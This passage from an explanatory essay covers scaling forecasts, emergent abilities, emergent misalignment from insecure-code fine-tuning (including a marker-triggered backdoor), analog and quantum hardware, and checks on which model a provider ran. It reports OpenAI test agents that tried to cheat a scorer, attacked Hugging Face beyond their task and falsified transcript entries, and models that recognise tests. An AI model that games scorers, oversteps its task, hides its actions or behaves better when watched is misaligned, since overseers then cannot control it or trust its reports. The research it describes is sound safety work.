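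This is a successful forecast of a model not yet trained, at least for one average. The formula includes the amount of computation but nothing about how the chips perform it. Cheaper or faster chips help because they let a company afford more computation. The constants depend on the network's design and the training text, so a forecaster has to measure them on smaller models rather than calculate them from a circuit diagram.

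### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that didn't seem to follow such a smooth curve. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost every three-digit addition wrong, but performance rose sharply at 13 billion weights. Only the largest version, with 175 billion weights, could do four- and five-digit addition.

In another test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and OpenAI suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, later beat chance without the changes OpenAI had suggested.

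Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits and a model gets each digit right with probability p. If the digits are independent, which is only roughly true, the chance of getting all five right is p^5:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
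|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |

The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the score for whole answers stays near zero and then climbs quickly. A small test makes the climb look even more abrupt, because a model that is right 0.2% of the time will probably score zero on 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. When they scored the same answers by how many corrections each one needed, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they used many more test questions, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, depended on one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

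Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models' loss improved while their scores stayed close to chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, which also appear on tests where the model only has to choose an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that multiple-choice scoring is all-or-nothing too, since a model gets no credit for raising the right option's probability until that option ranks first.

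The choice of metric affects how easy a jump is to forecast, but the jump can still matter. If the shop's chatbot works out a refund and gets four digits out of five right, the customer still receives the wrong amount. A rise from 3% to 59% in fully correct answers would change whether the shop could use the chatbot. But someone who had measured the steady improvement in accuracy on individual digits could have predicted that rise.

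Some jumps in ability still appear when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on two large sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese. Even the probability of the correct answer, a continuous metric, began to improve only after the loss had fallen below a certain value. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric.

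Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "emergent", including whether the word still applies if an ability appears suddenly on one measure and gradually on a finer one, a question raised in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute. Wei and colleagues' definition covers both cases, while Schaeffer and colleagues reserve the word for sharp, unpredictable changes. The dispute was still unresolved in October 2026, when *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presented emergent abilities together with the objection about metrics.

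### The same training with a different seed

Most studies of scaling train one model of each size, so their results don't show whether a jump in ability is due to size or luck. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

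At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that handled them badly. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size might therefore see either a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone doesn't explain the split.

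They found something similar in a real language model with half a billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random numbers, then retrained it on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions, and repeated this with 80 random seeds. When multiple-choice questions made up 5% of the training text, nearly every model failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some models learned the format and others didn't, and above 20%, all of them learned it. The training loss, which is the quantity that scaling laws forecast, showed no such split, so models with similar losses can differ in whether they answer in the required format.

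Seeds can also affect which rule a model learns. An English speaker turns "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question by moving "will", the main clause's auxiliary verb. A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence and gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Zhao and colleagues trained models on questions that fitted both rules, then tested them on sentences like the one about the dog. With the same data and network, most seeds led to the English rule and a few to the simpler one.

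In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the network. They used Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, and compared ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one task, the prompt is the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by the numbers from 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. Some of the smaller models never learned this, but all ten models with 160 million weights did, as did all ten with 410 million.

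The models that learned the task did so abruptly, just as some parts of their attention began to pick out the relevant earlier tokens. Baherwani and colleagues copied these attention patterns into the version of the model saved just before the jump in performance, and this recovered most of the missing performance. What the weights had learned to do therefore explains the jump. Larger models developed these patterns earlier and more reliably.

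Rounding differences during training can act much like a new seed, so a different kernel could in principle determine whether a borderline model learns to count. But nobody could predict the outcome from the chip's design. It is also unclear how much seeds matter for the largest models, because nobody can afford to train one 80 times.

### Forecasts of particular abilities

Developers sometimes forecast a test score in two steps. Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024, on a set of school science questions called ARC Challenge. It first used small models to estimate the loss the full-size model would have on the correct answers. It then converted that loss into a score, using how loss and score were related in the small models and in its older Llama 2 models. The forecast covered a ten-thousandfold increase in computation and was only slightly too low.

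Forecasting a test score from loss works best when some existing models already do fairly well on the test. If every model so far has scored at chance, the forecaster has no data on how a lower loss turns into a higher score. Wei and colleagues also noted that they could see hidden progress in their loss measurements but couldn't use them to predict the model size at which an ability would appear.

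Broader tests have been less encouraging. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed published results and found that scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. They also found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely. Zhao and colleagues suggest separately forecasting how likely a model of a given size is to acquire the ability and how well it will perform if it does.

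### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Fine-tuning, like size, can produce unplanned behaviour. It means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw but doesn't mention it. None of the examples discussed ethics, AI or human beings.

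The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world. On eight selected questions, another model judged about 20% of the answers misaligned, here meaning hostile or harmful. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that they had fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%, so the 20% partly reflects the choice of questions.

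In the comparison groups, models fine-tuned on secure code didn't develop the problem. Neither did models fine-tuned on examples where the user requested the same kind of insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the problem, and the context in which the assistant supplied it mattered. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of the Qwen models.

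In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when the user's message included a particular marker. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions about half the time when the marker was present, and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't. The weights and chips were the same in both cases, and only the prompt differed.

Later experiments made the effect stronger and easier to study. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They reached misalignment rates of up to 40% and found the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. Researchers at OpenAI found features inside GPT-4o that resembled "personas", including a toxic one that strongly influenced the misaligned answers. They restored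 good behaviour by fine-tuning the model on a few hundred harmless examples.

These results don't yet amount to a general explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that researchers have tested competing theories on different models and data, which makes the theories hard to compare. It also notes that the kind of misconduct varies with the training data. Insecure code tends to lead to control-seeking and privacy violations, while incorrect advice tends to lead to harmful recommendations. All the proposed causes concern the data, the training or the resulting features.

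### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had meant to isolate from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

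The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff to OpenAI along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days there and relied mainly on two kinds of record:

- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on the message board
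- about 1,300 transcripts, each with one agent's actions and its written reasoning.

The investigators reconstructed much of the story by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them and by questioning OpenAI's researchers. Many agents had the task of exploiting a flaw that couldn't be exploited, and they began looking for ways to cheat the automated scorer. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers, although OpenAI apparently hadn't built such a check. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents joined the attack even though they had written that it was outside their task.

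This is emergent behaviour in the broad sense, because nobody at OpenAI had asked for it and the agents achieved things as a group that they couldn't have achieved alone. The explanation involves tasks, messages and expectations, and would be much the same if the agents had run on another make of chip.

METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, because agents had experimented on a small scale with disguising their commands. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol agents. The Sol agents made mistakes, and METR couldn't rule out that their analysis was misleading.

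METR's account covers what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down, but not how training made them likely to do it. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another, but this was outside the scope of METR's investigation. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full inquiry should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it appeared suddenly.

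### Forecasting behaviour that testers haven't seen

Ordinary testing before release gives developers weak evidence about rare misconduct. If the shop tries 3,000 messages and its chatbot never reveals an address, the true rate of leaks could still be as high as about one in 1,000, which could mean 1,000 leaks in a million conversations.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the model's probabilities to get more information from the same tests. Even when the chatbot gives a safe reply, it had some small probability of giving a harmful one to the same message. Testers can estimate that probability for each message and see how the highest value grows as they try more messages.

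Suppose the riskiest of 100 messages has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of producing a leak, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6. The method assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in messages:

| Number of messages | Probability of a leak from the riskiest message |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
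| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 |

In this example, the shop could foresee a serious risk without having seen a leak. The paper tested such forecasts on real models and found that they could predict how often high-risk messages would turn up, even when none had appeared in testing. A more conventional statistical curve, the log-normal, slightly underestimated the most extreme probabilities and so greatly underestimated how often these messages would occur.

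This forecast, like any forecast of frequencies, holds only while new messages resemble the ones used in testing. A test of isolated agents could have missed the risk at OpenAI, because many of the messages that drew agents into the attack came from other agents.

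## What does digital hardware allow that analog or quantum hardware would not?

Digital hardware lets engineers copy a model exactly, return it to an earlier state and run it again. Copies on analog hardware are only approximate, and quantum physics rules out exact copies of an unknown quantum state. Exact copying helps people investigate what a model did and check that a company ran the model it claimed to run.

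### Running a language model on an analog chip

An analog chip can do the multiply-and-add steps of a forward pass without logic gates. Each memory cell stores a weight as a conductance, which is how easily the cell lets current through. The chip applies the inputs as voltages, one for each row of cells. The current through a cell is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column flow together, so their total is the sum of the products. This avoids moving weights between memory and processor, which can take more time and energy than the arithmetic. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) cites studies that project 40 to 140 times the energy efficiency of Nvidia's A100 GPU for models that fit on the chip.

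Analog hardware doesn't correct small errors. A digital gate can restore 0.9 volts to a 1 because only two values are possible. But if an analog cell should hold a weight of 0.30 and holds 0.27, the chip can't detect the error, because 0.27 is also a possible weight.

In analog chips that store a model's weights as conductances, errors in writing the weights stay the same from run to run, but they make two chips behave like slightly different models. Noise in reading the weights can make the same chip reply differently to the same message. The conductances also drift over time, so engineers can't easily restore a chip to the state it was in when it gave an earlier reply.

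Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, measured the loss of accuracy on a cluster of 16 analog chips. The chips did the matrix multiplications inside each layer, and digital hardware did the rest. The noise level was 0.15, which corresponds to a typical error of about 15% in each weight. By comparison, rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by at most 0.4%. The researchers tested two models on school maths problems:

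| | Llama-3 8B | LLaDA-8B |
|---|---|---|
| How it writes | One token after another | Fills in blanks over many rounds |
| Accuracy on digital hardware | 74.8% | 70.2% |
| Accuracy with analog chips | 51.2% | 62.8% |
| Provisional noise limit for a 2% loss | 0.03 | 0.09 |

LLaDA, a diffusion language model, starts with a text full of blanks, fills in the positions it is most confident about, and leaves the others for later rounds. In Llama, a wrong token immediately becomes part of the input for every later token. To test whether this timing matters, Feng and colleagues forced a small diffusion model to settle one token early or late. When they delayed the choice by eight rounds, a measure of how far the text then diverged fell from 0.835 to 0.265.

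Llama's behaviour clearly changed statistically. Its drop in accuracy would mean about 310 fewer right answers on a test of 1,319 questions, far more than chance could explain. Rounding differences on digital chips had no such clear effect.

Engineers may be able to prevent much of this loss. Karfakis and Gupta simulated Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, running on another type of analog memory one day after the weights were programmed. Its average accuracy fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. One cause is that a few large weights force all the others into a small part of the available range, where errors do more damage. To reduce this effect, the researchers mixed the weights before storing them. For example, 8 and 0 can become 5.66 and 5.66, their sum and difference divided by the square root of 2. Digital circuits undo the mixing afterwards, so an error-free chip would give the same result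 as it would without mixing. With this and related changes, accuracy rose to 72.2% without retraining.

Noise also causes problems if the chip stores the attention cache, the intermediate numbers for earlier tokens, in analog form. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) reports that the first and the most recent tokens are especially vulnerable to this noise. Protecting selected parts of the cache reduced average perplexity from 33.91 to 11.95. A perplexity of 12 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

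Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Two versions of a model could both get 72% of questions right and still refuse refunds at different rates. So the shop would have to measure the refusal rate on the analog chip, and again as the chip drifted.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, discussed a more extreme kind of analog system in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022). He contrasted it with digital hardware, where a model's weights are separate from any one machine. If a server breaks, the same weights will work on another. Many copies of a model can also learn from different data and then combine the changes to their weights.

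Hinton contrasted this with "mortal computation", in which a system learns to use the quirks of its own hardware. Its weights would be of little use on another device, so its knowledge would be lost when the hardware failed. A second device could learn to imitate the first one's outputs, but this would transfer the knowledge only approximately. Hinton thought giving up exact copies might allow much cheaper hardware that used far less energy.

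The analog chips in the experiments above aren't mortal in this sense, because engineers still have a digital copy of the intended weights and can program it into a new chip. Training a model on its own analog device would bring it closer to Hinton's idea. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) leaves the original weights fixed on the chip and trains a small set of extra weights to suit the task and the hardware's imperfections. If the extra weights compensate for one chip's particular errors, they may work less well on another.

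### Why a quantum state can't be copied

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, but before the measurement the qubit can be in a combination of both. In an equal combination, each result has a probability of 50%. The measurement destroys the combination, so immediately repeating a measurement that gave 1 will give 1 again.

Suppose that a machine could copy qubits. It would turn a 0 into two 0s and a 1 into two 1s. Quantum operations are linear, which means that a combination of inputs produces the same combination of outputs. An equal combination of 0 and 1 would therefore become an equal combination of "both 0" and "both 1". Two real copies would give different results:

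| Result of measuring both qubits | Probability with the machine | Probability with two real copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0 and 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 and 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 25% |

A machine that copies the quantum states 0 and 1 correctly can't also copy every combination of them, a result called the no-cloning theorem. It applies only to unknown states, because engineers who know how they prepared a state can prepare it again.

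Quantum learning systems may be easier to copy than the no-cloning theorem suggests. In *Supervised Learning with Quantum-Enhanced Feature Spaces* (2019), Havlíček, Córcoles and colleagues trained a small classifier on two superconducting qubits. The classifier learned a list of settings for the quantum circuit, which are ordinary numbers that anyone can copy. The researchers ran each circuit many times and used the frequencies of the results. As with coin tosses, these frequencies are easier to predict than any single result, but nobody can replay the individual results by setting a seed.

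Engineers couldn't back up a system that learned by storing unknown quantum states, as they can a digital one. *Quantum Advantage in Learning from Experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2022) used up to 40 qubits to show that measuring two stored states together can reveal some properties with far fewer experiments than measuring each state separately. The paper's experiments didn't involve anything like a chatbot, so we can learn little from them about how predictable a large quantum AI system would be.

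### Does copying separate AI from people?

In *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, the text of a 2024 talk, Aaronson argues that the ability to copy digital AI may distinguish it from people. People live only once, but a user who dislikes a chatbot's poem can go back and generate a thousand others. He therefore thinks the chatbot never really "commits" to one.

This contrast would disappear if people could be copied too. Aaronson considers two possibilities. One is that everything that matters about a person is in the neurons and their connections, and quantum effects are irrelevant noise, so a sufficiently good scan could copy the person. The other is that a true copy would have to include details down to the molecules, in which case the no-cloning theorem would make it impossible. No machine could then reliably forecast even the probabilities of someone's choices far into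 the future without measurements that changed the person.

Aaronson's argument depends on initial quantum states that nobody knows, which leave us unable to calculate even the probability of each measurement result. It doesn't depend on the ordinary randomness of quantum measurements, where someone who knows the initial state can calculate those probabilities. He suggests that particles in such unknown states, some dating from shortly after the Big Bang, might occasionally affect whether a neuron fires. He claims only that nobody can refute the idea that these particles give people free will, and accepts that nobody can prove it.

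On this view, connecting a chatbot to a quantum random number generator wouldn't make the chatbot special. Aaronson points out that if someone disconnected the generator, the chatbot would behave just as intelligently and would then be easy to copy.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, raised several objections in the comments on *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, a later post on Aaronson's blog. She argued that people act for reasons, which makes them largely predictable, and that someone whose choices came from arbitrary quantum information would hardly have a mind. She also pointed out that we judge whether others are conscious from their behaviour, without knowing any quantum physics.

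Kosoy illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a scientist secretly replaces the unknown quantum state in a baby's brain with one he has prepared and recorded. The baby, Alice, grows up normally, marries and has three children. Because of the scientist's records, she could in principle be cloned. Kosoy asks whether this means Alice isn't conscious, and whether she would suddenly become conscious if an explosion destroyed the records.

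Aaronson had replied to her first objections that he would change his view if the evidence went against it. He also denied that choices must be either fixed by reasons or arbitrary. He suggested that when there are good reasons for two different actions, deciding between them may create a new preference.

Kosoy's example is a strong objection to the view that people are valuable because they are unpredictable, since Alice's predictability depends on the scientist's files rather than on anything about her. It doesn't affect the narrower claim about hardware. Engineers can copy a chatbot's state without disturbing it, and nobody knows whether the same is possible for a brain.

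Aaronson also reports Hinton's proposal that companies build powerful AI only on noisy analog hardware until researchers know how to make it safe. A dangerous system then couldn't easily copy or improve itself. Aaronson expects many people to doubt that companies will do this, because digital AI is more convenient and could make so much money. Analog hardware would also make it harder for investigators to copy and rerun the system.

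### Replaying an incident

An exact copy also lets investigators test what caused an incident. Suppose the shop's chatbot refused a refund after reading a long policy document. Engineers can restore the state from just before the refusal, delete one paragraph of the document and run the model again. If nothing else has changed and the chatbot now grants the refund, the refusal depended on that paragraph. On an analog chip with noisy readings, the second reply might have differed anyway, so engineers would need to compare many runs.

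*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* lists what a provider must record so that someone else can reproduce a model's calculations on Nvidia hardware:

1. the exact type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format the provider used
3. how the provider divided the model among chips
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each forward pass.

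The batch size is the only item that normally changes during use, and recording it takes one whole number per forward pass. A provider with batch-invariant kernels can skip recording it. To replay a run, investigators also need the usual records, such as the input and the seed.

The exceptions were some models that store their weights as low-precision whole numbers, which gave different results on repeated runs. The cause was atomic adds in the kernel that converts those weights back to floating-point numbers. The results of one version of Qwen3-8B varied between runs with this kernel but repeated exactly with another.

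The study also shows that investigators don't always need the same chip. A program written for the study imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. In a test on a 4,000-token text, it exactly reproduced all 71 million numbers compared from an attention block. However, the program doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token and include most of the largest models. The study also didn't test training or chips from other manufacturers.

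Replaying an agent's run also requires giving it the same tool results and messages it received the first time. For one of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, these would include everything it had read from the other agents.

### Checking which model a provider ran

A company can save money by secretly running a cheaper version of the model it advertises, for example one with weights rounded to 4 bits. Mistakes can also make a service worse. In one comparison of companies offering the Kimi K2 model, some matched the reference version only 61 to 72% of the time on rough measures of tool use.

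If a checker can reproduce a provider's calculations exactly, it can use a simple test to find false records. The provider stores a short fingerprint of some numbers from late in the calculation, and the checker recalculates those numbers and compares the fingerprints. A single mismatch shows that the provider's records are wrong. The checker only needs to test a random sample of the records. If a share p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one false record among k random samples is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 random records gives a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

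Many providers use different chips and software from the checker, so their results won't match exactly. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that tolerates small differences. The test relies on a sampling method in which the software adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If the provider and the checker use the same seed, they add the same random numbers.

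In the toy refund example, suppose that the seed produces these numbers:

| Candidate | Score | Random number | Total | Gap from the highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 0.15 |
| escalate the case | 1.35 | 1.4 | 2.75 | 0 |
| ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.45 |
| deny the request | −1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 3.15 |

Suppose the checker expects the output "escalate the case". If the provider's model outputs "look up the order" instead, rounding might explain the small gap, but it is very unlikely to explain "deny the request". The checker averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest set-ups.

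Karvonen and colleagues tested three models, with about a million tokens for each set-up. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest providers and the checker. The test detected 4-bit weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. On the two smaller models, it typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, an attention cache stored in 8 bits. A second version of the test compares compressed internal numbers and could detect 4-bit weights from only two tokens. However, this version requires the provider to send extra data, and it doesn't check how the provider chose its tokens.

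The shared seed makes cheating harder. A simpler test checks only whether the provider's tokens have about the right probabilities. Karvonen and colleagues defeated that test by substituting a model with 4-bit weights and adjusting its temperature, but their own test, which uses the shared seed, still detected the substitution.

Differences between chips made the test less sensitive. When it had to accept results from two types of GPU, its standard version couldn't reliably tell whether one model was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, though combining the gaps differently helped. Analog hardware would probably make this problem worse, because a checker who accepted its large random errors would also have to accept some real changes to the model.

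The checker needs a copy of the model for all of these tests. Customers can check an open model themselves, but they would have to rely on an auditor with access to the weights for a secret one. A successful check shows only that the provider ran the stated model, which may be unsafe.

### Rebuilding a model from scratch

A similar check can cover how a company made the model. Software developers call a build reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code and tools gets exactly the same program. For AI, this would mean repeating the training and getting exactly the same weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* argues that such checks are the only practical way to audit a model with a trillion weights, because nobody can tell from reading the weights whether someone tampered with the training data.

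The paper proposes seven requirements. Developers would have to:

- list every input, including the exact training text and starting weights
- make the training repeatable
- specify the software and hardware
- let independent organisations publish their own checks
- log any changes that a system makes to itself
- ensure that a system that rewrites its own training code stays reproducible
- keep the cost of all this affordable.

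The paper describes the requirement about self-rewriting systems as an open research problem. It also accepts that repeating all the training of a trillion-weight model would be unrealistically expensive at 2026 prices, and suggests rebuilding only samples of that training, as people can already do with OPEN-1B's much smaller model.

Checking a random sample of training steps works well if a developer tampered with many of them, but it can miss a single change. If one of 100,000 steps was altered, checking 1,000 at random would find it only 1% of the time. Even rerunning the entire training process would show only that the stated data and code produced these weights. If that data contained harmful examples, the retrained model would learn from them too.

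### Limits of testing a copy

A copy with the same weights can still behave differently in a test because it receives different inputs. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a marker, and it would have looked safe to any tester who didn't know about the marker.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, giving thousands of exact copies the same test won't show how it behaves in real use.

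When testers replay a past conversation exactly, the model can't behave better because someone is watching. If the weights, inputs and numerical conditions are all the same, it must produce the same reply. Testers can't rule this out in the same way when they write new inputs, which they have to do to learn about situations that haven't occurred yet.

### Does repeatability hide the range of answers?

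In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that providers shouldn't make repeatable output the default. A tester who sees only one of a model's possible replies may miss rare but dangerous ones.

The toy refund example supports part of this. With greedy decoding, the model always looks up the order, so a tester would never see it deny the request. Each sampled reply has a 1.9% chance of being a denial, so a tester who sampled 100 replies would have an 85% chance of seeing at least one.

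Joshi and colleagues also compared 17 models on four language tasks, using original and reworded questions. Each model gave either one greedy answer (the "deterministic" condition) or ten sampled answers, of which the most common counted (the "stochastic" condition). They divided accuracy on the reworded questions by accuracy on the originals. For Claude, this ratio was 0.79 to 0.82 in the deterministic condition and 0.85 to 0.91 in the stochastic condition.

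One condition used ten times as many answers as the other, so this isn't a fair test of repeatability. The size of the gap is also puzzling, because if a model replies with only a label, greedy decoding picks the most likely label, and a vote among many samples should usually pick the same one. Voting could help more if the models wrote some reasoning before the label.

More importantly, repeatable output doesn't require greedy decoding. With repeatable kernels, the shop can test its chatbot on the same complaint with seeds from 1 to 1,000, see a range of replies, and replay any of them exactly by reusing its seed. Joshi and colleagues distinguish random sampling from numerical variation, and accept that debugging requires repeatable modes. Their evidence is therefore a reason to judge a model by more than one answer, each of which can still be repeatable.

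They also point out that repeatability creates a security risk. If the shop's chatbot always gives the same reply to the same message, anyone who finds a message that makes it reveal a customer's address can rely on that message to work every time.
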